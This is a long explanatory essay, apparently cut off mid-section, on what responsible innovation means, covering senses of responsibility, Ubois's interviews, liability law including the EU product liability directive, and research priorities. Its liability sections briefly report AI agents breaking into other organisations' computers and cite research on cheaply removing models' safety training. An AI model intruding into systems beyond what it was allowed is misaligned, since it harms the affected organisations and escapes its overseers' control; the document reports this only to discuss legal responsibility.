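# What it means for an innovator to be responsible: competing definitions and who holds them

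## What does it mean to call an innovator responsible?

Responsible innovation is the idea that people who introduce new technologies owe others more than a working, legal product. Innovators include any researcher, engineer, founder, company or funder whose choices help carry a technology from research to use. Few of them would say they oppose responsibility, but they disagree about what it requires.

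The Bassetti Foundation, an organisation in Milan that promotes responsibility in innovation, has described how professions differ in their approach to responsibility. Lawyers tend to ask who is liable when something goes wrong. Economists look for costs and risks that a firm has shifted onto other people. Designers who build around the user's wishes may conclude that the user is responsible, and university administrators may pass the question to a review board. The foundation's president, Piero Bassetti, commissioned a booklet of interviews, Jeff Ubois's *Conversations on Innovation, Power, and Responsibility*, and wrote in its foreword that many of the people interviewed talk about responsibility, "but they do not mean the same thing". Ubois drew four definitions from the interviews.

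### Five senses of one word

In a 1967 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a short story about a sea captain who was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. The captain was drunk throughout the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship, although he held the winter storms responsible. Some people thought him mad, but his doctors judged him responsible for his actions. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligent conduct, and a civil court held him responsible for the loss of life and property. He had never been a responsible person. Readers follow the story easily, even though the word "responsible" changes its meaning as the story goes on. Gardner (2008) writes in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* that earlier writers on the subject often argued at cross-purposes, sometimes with themselves, about which sense they had in mind.

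Calling an innovator responsible for something can mean only that they were a cause of it. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, gives the everyday example of asking what weather pattern is responsible for a humid summer, which assigns no blame. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, deliberately set a low bar for this kind of responsibility. An actor is causally responsible for an event if the actor was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together sufficed to bring it about, even if other causes were more important. By that test, the inventors of the lithium-ion battery are causally responsible for many phones and some house fires.

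The captain's responsibility for his passengers came with his job, just as responsibility for a child comes with being a parent. Porter and colleagues divide these role responsibilities into tasks, moral duties and legal duties. They also propose tests for whether it is reasonable to assign one to somebody. The duty should be clear and suit the context, the person should be able to carry it out, and it should not conflict with their other duties. A manager's order to an engineer to ship a product on a fixed date, whether or not it is safe, fails the last test because it conflicts with her duty to protect the people who use it.

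The courts meant liability. Tognazzini imagines a party guest who knocks over an expensive vase. When the host asks who is responsible, she wants to know whose fault it was, whom she may be angry with and perhaps who will pay. If a two-year-old did it, the child caused the breakage just as surely but is not to blame, because a small child lacks the necessary understanding and self-control. Having those abilities is responsibility as capacity, which the captain's doctors were assessing. The remaining sense is good character. A neighbour one would trust with the house keys during a holiday is a responsible person, and this description does not refer to any particular event.

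Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six concepts, these five and responsibility for an outcome, and uses the connections between them to explain why disputes about responsibility get stuck. She argues that a causal link alone never settles who is responsible for an outcome, because every outcome has too many causes, and that it is a person's duties that make it fair to single that person out.

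Ubois's introduction repeats the old question of whether the theoretical physicists of the 1920s and 1930s were responsible for Hiroshima. Two people can give opposite answers and both be right if one is talking about cause and the other about blame. The physicists' work was a cause, because there would have been no bomb without it. But it is much harder to name a duty that they broke in the 1920s, or to blame them for a weapon that hardly anyone could then foresee. What people believe about the facts behind a verdict can also change long afterwards. Ubois cites the physicist Freeman Dyson, who used to think that the bombings had perhaps ended the war with Japan and said in 2008 that he no longer thought so.

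### Looking back and looking forward

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "What is a person responsible for?" can be a question about fault, as after an accident, or about duties, as on someone's first day in a job. Backward-looking responsibility means answering for what has happened, and forward-looking responsibility means having a duty to see to what will happen.

Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, distinguishes forward-looking from backward-looking responsibility and defines each as a relation between two parties, A and B. A is responsible to B in the forward-looking sense if A owes it to B to make sure something happens. A is responsible to B in the backward-looking sense if it is fitting for B to hold A responsible for something. Obligation and good character are mainly forward-looking, while accountability, blame and liability are mainly backward-looking.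 He sets three conditions for holding people accountable after the fact: they had the capacity to act responsibly, they had some causal connection with the outcome, and they did something wrong. Even then, they may not be to blame if they could not have known what would happen or had no real choice.

Forward-looking responsibility can be the more demanding of the two. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, argues that many ordinary duties are duties to achieve a result. Parents must see to it that their children are fed, and a ship's captain must bring the ship safely to its destination. Trying hard is not enough to fulfil either duty. It is unclear whether innovators can have so strong a duty. A captain is in command for the whole voyage, but a chemist who discovers a useful molecule may lose all control of it within a year, and Porter and colleagues would say that a duty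 nobody can perform is badly assigned. The chemist plausibly still has a smaller duty to look ahead and warn people. Responsible innovation, an academic and policy programme prominent in Europe since about 2011, concentrates on forward-looking responsibility. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that its literature has mostly neglected accountability.

Both kinds of responsibility depend on what an innovator can know. In Grunwald's concept of responsibility (*Responsible Innovation*, 2011), someone assumes responsibility for something relative to a body of rules and to the quality of the available knowledge about consequences. A structural engineer can calculate the load on a bridge, but someone working on a technology with no track record may be able to say only that certain consequences are possible. A rule that suits the engineer may make no sense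 for the other innovator.

### From the laboratory to general use

Knowledge and control both change as a technology matures. Ubois pictures innovation as an arc from basic research through applied research and commercial development to general adoption. He concedes that this straight line leaves out much of how technologies spread, but he keeps it because most people understand it and it lets him ask who should do what at each stage. For basic research, he asks whether scientists keep the right to publish their findings and whether they talk to anyone outside their field. For applied research, he asks what restrictions funders impose. Once a company is selling the technology, he asks whether it will look beyond its own legal liability. After wide adoption, he asks whether anyone has the means to respond to unexpected consequences and a commitment to reduce the harm. He presents the scheme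 as suggestive and does not claim that it is complete.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in 1980 whose influence on later work Genus and Stirling trace. In the early stages of a technology, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow". The people involved also change, since the scientist of the first stage has usually left by the last, and the firm that sells the product had no part in the discovery. When so many people contribute to an outcome, each can truthfully say that someone else contributed more. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

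### Ubois's twelve conversations

The Bassetti Foundation put Ubois's booklet online in January 2010. According to its publication page, Ubois wanted to find approaches to responsibility that people could copy from one field to another, and a language that practitioners in different fields could use to discuss them. He held twelve informal conversations with thirteen people, two of whom spoke together. Four conversations concern genetics and healthcare, two nanotechnology, four robotics and computing, and two design. The booklet summarizes each in a few small pages, with quotations.

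These conversations are not a representative survey. The foundation looked for innovators whose tools embodied deliberately chosen values, and for heads of institutions with an interest in policy and wide contacts among innovators. Ubois says that casting a wide net mattered more than getting a valid sample. Several of the thirteen, including the heads of three bioethics centres, study or advise innovators more than they innovate. Some already knew the sponsor, since the Bassetti Foundation's *A short review* (2010) describes three of them as friends of the foundation. People chosen this way have probably thought about responsibility far more than the average engineer has. Their conversations can show that some thoughtful practitioners hold a certain view and how they express it, but not how common that view is.

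That caution applies to the booklet's most sweeping finding, Ubois's report of "nearly universal dissatisfaction" with the existing mechanisms for keeping innovation responsible. Institutional review boards, the committees that approve or refuse research on human subjects at American universities, drew particular criticism. Interviewees also complained about legislators' poor grasp of science, crude public debate and the futility of whistleblowing, and several mentioned academic careers that reward narrow specialisation. Nearly everyone was unhappy with something, but the complaints do not amount to a shared diagnosis. The long case against review boards comes from one interviewee, Michael Twidale, and the dismissal of whistleblowing from another, Christine Peterson.

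### Four definitions

Ubois found that his interviewees could picture innovation easily and had more trouble with responsibility, though most had a working definition of it. In his closing chapter, he lists four of these definitions in one sentence, as examples. An imaginary laboratory that breeds drought-tolerant wheat will help distinguish them.

Under the first, the downstream-effects definition, responsibility is "the sum total of our downstream effects". The laboratory is responsible for everything its wheat does, from saving harvests to crossbreeding with wild grasses. Taken literally, the phrase covers good effects as well as bad, whether or not the breeders could have foreseen them.

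The second is the resource-allocation definition, "wise allocation of limited intellectual, economic or environmental resources". Even if the wheat harmed nobody and sold well, the laboratory could fall short by this definition if the same breeders and money could have saved a crop that many more people depend on.

Ubois's third definition is engagement with others "in an active search for other stakeholders outside one's normal sphere". A stakeholder is a person or group that affects an innovation or is affected by it. Under this stakeholder-engagement definition, the laboratory has to find the farmers, millers and neighbouring growers it would never otherwise meet. Ubois's wording covers only searching and engaging. The fuller version, close to what the responsible-innovation literature calls responsiveness, also requires that these people be able to change the laboratory's decisions.

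The last is "a refusal to yield to particular political, religious, and economic powers". If the ministry paying for the wheat asks the breeders to keep quiet about a failed trial and they publish anyway, they have been responsible in Ubois's sense. Refusing to yield to power is different from refusing to hold it, though the two are easy to confuse. The same laboratory could defy every minister who objected while using a patent on its wheat to control a region's seed supply. A critic who fears concentrated power would want it to give up the patent, but if it did so under government pressure, it would be giving up power by yielding. "Refusal of power" could describe either idea, so anyone who uses the phrase has to say which one they mean.

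Ubois does not record who held which definition. He names three interviewees, Ignacio Chapela, Thomas Murray and Mikko Ahonen, as holding the related view that innovators must stay engaged with people outside their own field, but the rest is his own summary. He also asks what would be irresponsible. One of his answers is choosing to work on or fund technologies with small payoffs or high social costs, which combines the first two definitions. Another is taking research money indiscriminately from sources that have no clear policy on downstream effects.

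The definitions differ in what the innovator must do and also in whom the innovator must answer to, which is easy to overlook. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, treats responsibility as a relation between parties and recommends asking to whom an agent is responsible. Ubois did not sort his definitions this way, so the table is one reading of them. It splits the fourth definition into its two versions.

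| Definition | Main sense of "responsible" | Whom the innovator answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream effects | Cause and liability, mostly backward-looking | The people whom the technology helps or harms |
| Resource allocation | Duty, forward-looking | Those who supplied the resources, and those whom another use of them would have helped |
| Stakeholder engagement | Duty, forward-looking | Stakeholders, including those the innovator has yet to find |
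| Refusal of power: not yielding | Good character | The innovator's own conscience and profession, and the public that would suffer if the innovator gave in |
| Refusal of power: not gathering it | Duty, forward-looking | The people over whom the innovator would otherwise have power |

The first row depends on luck in a way the others do not. An outsider could in principle judge on the day of the decision whether the wheat breeders chose a worthwhile problem, consulted the farmers or stood up to the ministry. But it may take thirty years to learn whether the downstream effects of their work were good, and those effects may depend largely on people the breeders never met.

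## Must innovators answer for downstream effects?

Under the downstream-effects definition, an innovator is responsible for the innovation's later effects. One argument for this definition is fairness to the people harmed. If a new pesticide poisons a farm worker, the injury is the same whether or not the chemist meant well, and it seems unfair for the company to keep the profit while the worker bears the loss. Innovators who expect to answer for the results also have a reason to look for problems in advance.

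The definition is ambiguous because "effects" can mean the actual effects, the expected effects (the average of everything that might have happened, weighted by probability), or the effects that a sensible person in the innovator's position would have foreseen.

### One tool, three verdicts

Suppose an engineer can release a tool that has a 90% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 600 units of harm. The expected value of releasing it is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = +30, compared with zero for withholding it, so she releases it. The harm occurs, and the world is worse off by 600 units. Did she act responsibly?

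If innovators are judged by actual effects, one whose tool fails did not act responsibly, but the same decision on the same evidence would have counted as responsible if the tool had worked. Philosophers call this moral luck, a term Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced in the 1970s. In a version of one of Nagel's examples, two lorry drivers neglect their brakes. A child runs in front of one lorry and dies, while the other driver gets home without incident. Most people blame the first driver far more, although both were equally careless. Nagel did not think the puzzle had a neat solution, because people believe that nobody should be blamed for what they cannot control, yet they continue to blame others for such things.

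Judged by expected effects, the engineer was right to release the tool, even though it led to a loss. A hundred independent tools like hers would produce a net gain of 3,000 on average. But this judgment depends on the estimated 10% chance of harm. The tool breaks even at one in seven, or about 14%, and at 15% the expected value falls to 85 − 90 = −5. Few people can tell 10% from 15% for a tool that nobody has used before, and the engineer has a motive to believe the lower figure. The average also doesn't show who gains and who loses, since the 100 may go to her customers while the 600 falls on strangers.

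If innovators must answer for reasonably foreseeable effects, she must answer for the 600, because she knew it could happen. She would not have to answer for harm that came about in a way no competent engineer could have suspected. Whether she has anything to answer for still depends on luck, but only on how the risks she accepted turn out.

Separating blame from compensation resolves some of the disagreement. One can consistently hold that the engineer was right to release the tool and that she should pay the people it hurt. Foreseeability is the fairer standard for blame because she could have acted on the harms she could foresee. Actual effects are the better basis for compensation, since the average outcome doesn't help someone who was injured.

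### Three firms and a harm of 90

Suppose that a device injures people, causing 90 units of harm in total, and that making it required a chip from one firm, software from another and assembly by a third. Lawyers commonly ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" a particular party's conduct. Without any one of the firms, there would have been no device and no injuries. The test therefore assigns all 90 units to each firm, for a total of 270, three times the harm that occurred.

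The "but for" test of causation fails in the opposite direction when any one firm's actions would have been enough to cause the harm. For example, three factories might each pour enough waste into a river to kill all the fish. The fish would still die if any one factory had not polluted, so none of them counts as a cause under the test.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method of dividing the gains from cooperation, which also works for harms. Each firm's share is the harm it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the firms could join one at a time. Suppose three firms cause a total harm of 90. They can join in six orders. If all three are necessary for the harm, the last to join adds all of it. Each firm is last in two of the six orders, so its share is 2/6 × 90 = 30. If any one firm would have been enough, the first to join adds all the harm. Each firm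 is first in two of the six orders, so its share is again 30. The shares add up to 90 in both cases.

Equal shares look fair only if we know nothing else about the firms. If the chip maker hid a failed safety test and the other two relied on its certificate, each firm's share is still 30, because the method measures contributions to the outcome and ignores fault. The shares also depend on who is included. Adding the power company, without which nobody could have made the device either, reduces each share to 22.5. We therefore need a prior judgement about duties to decide whom to include, which is close to Vincent's point that we can single people out by their duties when we can't do so by causation.

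When several wrongdoers cause one injury, courts in many countries often let the victim collect the full amount from any of them and leave the wrongdoers to settle their shares afterward. This rule, called joint and several liability, can be hard on whichever firm has the most money, but it keeps the problem of many hands from leaving the victim unpaid.

### Acting before anyone knows

Holding innovators responsible only for harm they could foresee has a serious weakness when the technology is new. According to Collingridge's dilemma, a technology is easiest to control before its effects are known, so this standard will excuse innovators at the stage when they have the most influence.

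Collingridge thought there were ways round this. He advised people to keep several technical options open, choose designs that still work when someone has made a mistake, and stop any one system from becoming too entrenched to replace. Many small power plants, for example, leave more room to change course than a few enormous ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. Even when people cannot predict a technology's effects, they may know from similar past decisions which kinds of mistake are damaging. On this approach, an innovator can be responsible for whether the effects can be corrected, even without knowing what they will be. However, keeping alternatives available costs money even if nothing goes wrong.

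In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), the philosopher of science Heather Douglas argues that scientists have a limited duty to foresee the effects of their work. Following the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, she calls people reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one unknowingly when they should have known. Everyone has a duty to avoid both, and Douglas argues that pursuing knowledge does not exempt scientists. They could pass the duty to somebody else only if that person watched their research closely and had the authority to stop it. Most scientists would strongly dislike such oversight, so they have to keep the responsibility if they want to keep their autonomy.

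She expects scientists to foresee what their competent colleagues could foresee, which gives a usable answer to Ubois's question about the physicists and Hiroshima. James Chadwick had no reason to expect a bomb when he discovered the neutron in 1932. Within months of the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938, however, physicists in several countries were discussing explosive chain reactions, and ignorance was no longer an excuse. Her standard is weaker when a whole field overlooks the same risk, because a scientist who is no more careless than her colleagues will meet it.

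Hans Jonas argued for a much heavier duty in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979 in German, 1984 in English). He held that earlier ethics dealt with people who lived at the same time and could answer one another, whereas modern technology can harm distant generations, who cannot complain, bargain or repay anyone. He took as his model a parent's responsibility for a newborn, who is owed care without giving anything in return, and derived a duty to preserve the conditions for genuinely human life. Because our power to act has outgrown our ability to predict the results, he thought a forecast of disaster should count for more than a forecast of success when the stakes are this high. He would forbid any gamble that risked the end of humanity, whatever the odds.

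That rule is persuasive when refusing a technology is safe, but it gives no guidance when refusal could also end in disaster. For example, abandoning a line of vaccine research for fear of misuse could leave people defenceless in the next pandemic.

In their 2013 essay *What Is "Responsible" about Responsible Innovation?*, Alexei Grinbaum and Christopher Groves also start from parenthood but draw a different lesson about prediction. Parents cannot know what their child will do at forty, and nobody holds them accountable for all of it, but they still owe the child attention, instruction and a decent start. Grinbaum and Groves argue that innovators can likewise owe care to the future even where they cannot predict it. They can examine what a technology is for, consider who will come to depend on it and stay involved as it develops.

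Care gives innovators something they can do today, unlike a duty to foresee the unforeseeable. But it is harder to tell when they have failed at it, and almost any company can describe itself as caring. Genus and Stirling report, with some disapproval, that Grinbaum and Groves also criticise accountability for its "traumatic" and "infantilising" effects on innovators. Care seems a good account of what innovators owe before the effects of their work are known, but it is a poor reason to excuse them afterwards.

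### Warn, document or leave it to politicians

Three of the people Ubois interviewed disagree about how much of this work belongs to innovators. Arthur Caplan, who then directed the bioethics centre at the University of Pennsylvania, expected them to notice problems and alert other people, but not to solve the social difficulties that follow. He said he was never happier than when a veterinary scientist told him about an animal experiment that would raise a big issue if anyone tried it on people. AI researchers who attach statements of social impact to their papers are doing roughly what he asked. The duty is modest and draws on the innovator's main advantage, which is knowing early, but a warning achieves little unless somebody with authority acts on it. Lawrence Gasman, a nanotechnology market analyst in the same booklet, also doubted that innovators are good at predicting social effects,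 and called some people in his field the last whose social predictions he would believe.

Marc Smith, a sociologist who had worked at Microsoft Research, favored dealing with harms after they appear. In his view people seize a new power first and deal with its pathologies later. "How long was it from the Model T Ford to safety belts?" he asked. He proposed documenting negative externalities, the harms a product does to people who neither sell nor buy it, and making the data free and easy to use, so that governing a technology becomes a more ordinary regulatory problem. He thought stakeholders were easy to identify after the fact, because they are the people who sue the innovator. Smith's account fits cars well, because crashes are visible and a carmaker can add a belt to next year's model, but it fits badly where the damage is permanent, or where the people harmed never learn the cause or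 cannot afford a lawyer.

Roberto Verganti, who taught innovation management at the Politecnico di Milano and Harvard Business School, held that responsibility rests with politicians. Returning to the atomic bomb, he held President Truman responsible, not the engineers. He concluded that politicians need training in technology more than engineers need training in politics, though he admitted that this would not be easy. Democratic accountability supports his view, because voters can remove a president but not an engineer. Ubois objects that politicians may listen to powerful incumbents with a stake in resisting anything new. Timing is also a problem. Truman had a choice to make only because engineers had already built the bomb, and many technologies reach the public without any decision by politicians.

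The politicians in Verganti's account would need the warnings Caplan calls for to learn of a danger in time, and the records Smith calls for to learn whether their rules had worked. Verganti's position is therefore the hardest of the three to hold alone. An engineer who keeps quiet about a known hazard cannot leave the responsibility with a minister who never heard of it. Only Smith mentions payment, and he assumes that the victims will sue.

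### Negligence and strict liability

Liability law puts the downstream-effects definition into legal form, and the main choice is between negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, companies are generally liable if they "knew or should have known" of the danger, according to DT Next's editorial *Product liability*. Under strict liability, they are liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger owner, who in many jurisdictions is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts, despite taking precautions.

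Reasonable care can require more than an industry's usual practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court found a breach of duty because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. The same reasoning applies to the engineer's tool. A safeguard that cut the possible harm from 600 to 300 would lower the expected harm from 60 to 30, so it is worth up to 30. If it costs 20, leaving it out is negligent even if every competitor does the same. If it costs 40, she may reasonably leave it out, and the victims bear the whole 600 if the harm occurs.

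Strict liability would make an innovator pay for the harm her tool causes. This compensates the victims, and it need not stop a useful tool. Suppose the tool has a 90% chance of producing a benefit of 100 and a 10% chance of causing harm of 600. If she keeps the full benefit, she expects to earn 90 and pay out 60, so she goes ahead. But innovators seldom keep the full benefit. If her customers pay her 60 when the tool works and enjoy the other 40 themselves, she expects to earn 54 and pay out 60, so she abandons a tool that would on average have left society better off. Strict liability can also deter too little. A company with assets of 200 can pay no more than 200, which reduces its expected bill from 60 to 20.

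The second problem is worse for the largest harms. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for nuclear accidents in the United States at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims can expect quick payment, but Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap does not limit the damage an accident can do.

Since AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers in 2026, the idea that AI companies are liable for such harm has gained some unlikely supporters. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* lists the Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, the White House adviser David Sacks and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. People who agree that companies are liable may still disagree about which liability rule should apply. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*,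 argues that liability should be strict because advanced AI poses a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Kahn reports growing support for strict liability but warns that it might not work, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. American courts have hardly begun to decide such cases. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

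### What changes in Europe

European lawmakers have settled more of this question. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a claimant has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. This strict liability is milder than the tiger owner's, because it doesn't cover harm from products that aren't defective.

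Under the directive, software is a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect. According to the preamble, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Caplan's duty to warn, which may be enough for a scientist, therefore does not free a company from liability for selling a defective product. The preamble also provides that a manufacturer that designs a product able to learn and develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

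That comes close to making companies answer for actual effects, but foreseeability still matters, because a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states can depart from this development-risks defence only under tight conditions, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An AI company may struggle to use the defence because it knows that its system can surprise people, though it might still argue that nobody could have suspected the particular fault.

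The directive also limits downstream liability. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), claimants have three years from when they learn of the damage, and claims generally end after ten years, or twenty-five for injuries that are slow to appear. Only natural persons can claim, so a company could recover nothing under these rules if an AI agent broke into its servers. Claimants can recover for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not for a purely financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination alone.

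National governments have moved at different speeds. Germany had taken significant steps by late October 2026, while Spain was at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Matheson found on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft law. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products. It expects to report in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to legislate.

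In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue over someone's fault, mainly by giving them access to evidence and making causation easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026 at which Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already provides a full rulebook.

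However, the AI Act mostly regulates what companies must do in advance, and an injured person needs a claim for damages. The new product rules provide one only for products on the market or in service. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before any product is on sale. Partly for this reason, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that covers testing and development. Italy already has its own rules. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 allows people harmed by an AI system to obtain evidence, benefit from a presumption of causation that the defendant may rebut, and sue the liability insurer directly.

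### When somebody else does the harm

The hardest cases for the definition involve a developer, a firm that modifies the developer's model and a user who does damage with the result. Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, argued against holding developers liable for what others do. She was writing about SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed a month later, and she expected such rules to drive developers away from open-source release. She said that few artists would release anything if they were liable for every offensive work derived from theirs, and that carmakers could never sell a car if they had to prevent anyone from using one to drive a bomb into a marketplace.

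The car example proves less than it seems to. Manufacturers already have to allow for some misuse, which under the EU directive includes the behaviour of children and of machine operators who stop concentrating. A car bomb is different because nobody expects a safe car to refuse a murderous driver, but people may come to expect an AI model to refuse a murderous user. Kierans and colleagues prefer a comparison with nuclear power, where operators who fail to provide adequate security are liable for the harm third parties cause as a result. They conclude that AI companies should have clear responsibility for downstream harms even when other people misuse the systems. A developer that could have blocked the misuse at reasonable cost seems comparable to the careless nuclear operator. Howell's objection is much stronger when the developer could not have done so.

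Responsibility for downstream effects is harder to judge when others modify an AI model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite research in which people removed a model's safety training at fairly low cost and kept most of its capabilities. Firms can also weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model further on harmless data. The original developer cannot predict every change, and the modifying firm often knows little about how the model was built. In principle, ordinary negligence law applies to both and can cover dangers that regulators did not anticipate. But victims have trouble finding out what either party did, judges develop the law slowly, and a contract between the firms can determine which of them bears the cost. Williams and colleagues would require original developers to plan for modifications. If harm continued, they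 would consider direct duties for modifying firms, aimed mainly at those that knowingly remove safeguards.

Under the EU directive, a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market counts as a manufacturer. The victim can therefore sue that firm, though it remains open to argument whether a developer is liable if its safeguards were too easy to remove. Free and open-source software is exempt when its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product, the company is liable for the defects instead of the software's developers. But if a private individual downloads a free model from a non-commercial developer and uses it to hurt someone, the directive gives the victim no claim against the developer.

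## Must innovators spend scarce resources on the right problems?

A company could have its best chemists work for ten years on a slightly longer-lasting nail varnish without hurting anyone. It might still be irresponsible under the resource-allocation definition, because other problems deserved the chemists' time more. Economists would say that the project had a high opportunity cost, meaning that the best alternative it ruled out had a high value.

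### What a harmless project costs

Suppose a laboratory can put 100 researcher-years into one of two projects. A harmless project would produce 1 unit of benefit per researcher-year, and the other would produce 3. If the laboratory chooses the harmless project, it produces 100 units instead of 300, forgoing 200 units of benefit.

This calculation assumes that the last year of work on the better project achieves as much as the first, but research often has diminishing returns. Sandberg observes in *Differential Technology Development* that the first investigations of a new area gain a lot of knowledge, while later ones must be increasingly extensive to find anything new. Suppose the first 40 researcher-years on the better project are worth 3 units each, the next 40 are worth 1.5 each and any further years are worth 0.5 each. The best plan is then to spend 80 years on that project and 20 on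 the harmless one, for a total of 120 + 60 + 20 = 200 units. Spending all 100 years on the better project yields 190 units. Spending them all on the harmless project forgoes 100 units, compared with 200 in the earlier calculation.

The right choice also depends on what other people are doing. If other laboratories have already put 80 researcher-years into the better project, each further year there is worth only 0.5, and the harmless project becomes the better choice. An innovator therefore can't identify the most deserving problem by importance alone.

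Uncertainty about value changes the answer again. Suppose returns don't diminish, but the better project has only a 40% chance of producing 3 units a year and otherwise produces nothing. Committing all 100 years to it has an expected value of 0.4 × 300 = 120, only slightly more than the 100 from the safe project. If ten years of work would reveal whether the better project succeeds, the laboratory can try it for ten years and switch to the safe one if it fails, which raises the expected value to 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 90 = 174. As with the engineer's tool, nobody knows these numbers in advance, so it seems fair to expect a laboratory to compare the alternatives but not to be right every time.

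### Are forgone benefits just another effect?

If an innovator's effects include all the good she could have done but didn't, the resource-allocation definition reduces to the downstream-effects definition, because both then require her to do as much good as possible with what she has.

But this way of counting makes the nail-varnish company as irresponsible as one whose product does equivalent damage. Most people distinguish between harming someone and failing to help, and so does liability law. Under the EU's product liability directive, nobody can claim compensation for a medicine that no one developed, and it would be hard to say who the claimants were. Forgone benefits are a good reason to choose one project over another, but a poor basis for making anyone pay compensation.

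Even if the two definitions recommended the same total, they could differ about fairness. Suppose one project would bring 300 units of benefit to people who are already healthy and rich, and another 250 to people with an untreated disease. Adding up the effects favours the first project, but many people would think the second more deserving. The philosophers James Flory and Philip Kitcher proposed in 2004 that, as a starting point, each disease's share of research funding should match its share of the world's suffering from disease. Their rule protects people whom researchers neglect, but if applied rigidly it would send money to a terrible disease that nobody yet knows how to study, when the money could cure a milder one.

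The physicist Richard Jones points out in *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* (2014) that a market gives more weight to the preferences of people with more money. Markets therefore direct too little research to tropical diseases and too much to the desires of the very rich, such as private space travel.

Another issue is whose needs set the agenda. Mikko Ahonen, a Finnish open innovation researcher whom Ubois interviewed, treated taxpayers' return on publicly funded research as both an ethical and a political question. Even if a billionaire chose exactly the projects that an ideal committee would have chosen, people could still object that he should not be choosing for everyone.

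### Planned science and self-governing science

In the 1930s and 1940s, British scientists argued fiercely about who should choose which problems science works on. J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and a Marxist, made the case for planning in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). He thought that secrecy, duplication and lack of money kept science from doing much of what it could for human welfare, and that society should organise research around its needs. He meant his plans to be flexible and to leave room for fundamental research, but he didn't think the uncoordinated choices of scientists and firms would produce a sensible overall programme.

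His best-known opponent was Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi visited the Soviet Union in 1935. *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* (Hartl, 2012) describes his conversation there with the Bolshevik politician Nikolai Bukharin, who argued that science ultimately aimed to serve practical and economic needs and that seeking truth for its own sake was futile. According to the philosopher Márta Fehér, the Lysenko affair particularly horrified Polanyi. Soviet authorities had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Polanyi saw this as an example of how far state direction could corrupt a science.

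In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) explains his alternative with a giant jigsaw puzzle that a group of helpers must finish quickly. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, few pieces will fit together. If one person directs everybody, the group can do no better than that person could alone. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each can look for the next opening whenever someone fits a piece. Scientists coordinate in the same way by reading one another's published results.

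In Polanyi's account, scientists also try to make the most of scarce resources, in their case limited talent and materials, by choosing problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. He thought funders should move money from fields where it yields little scientific merit to fields where it would yield better work. No scientist can judge the whole of science, but each can judge the fields next to their own, and these overlapping judgements form a chain from astronomy to medicine.

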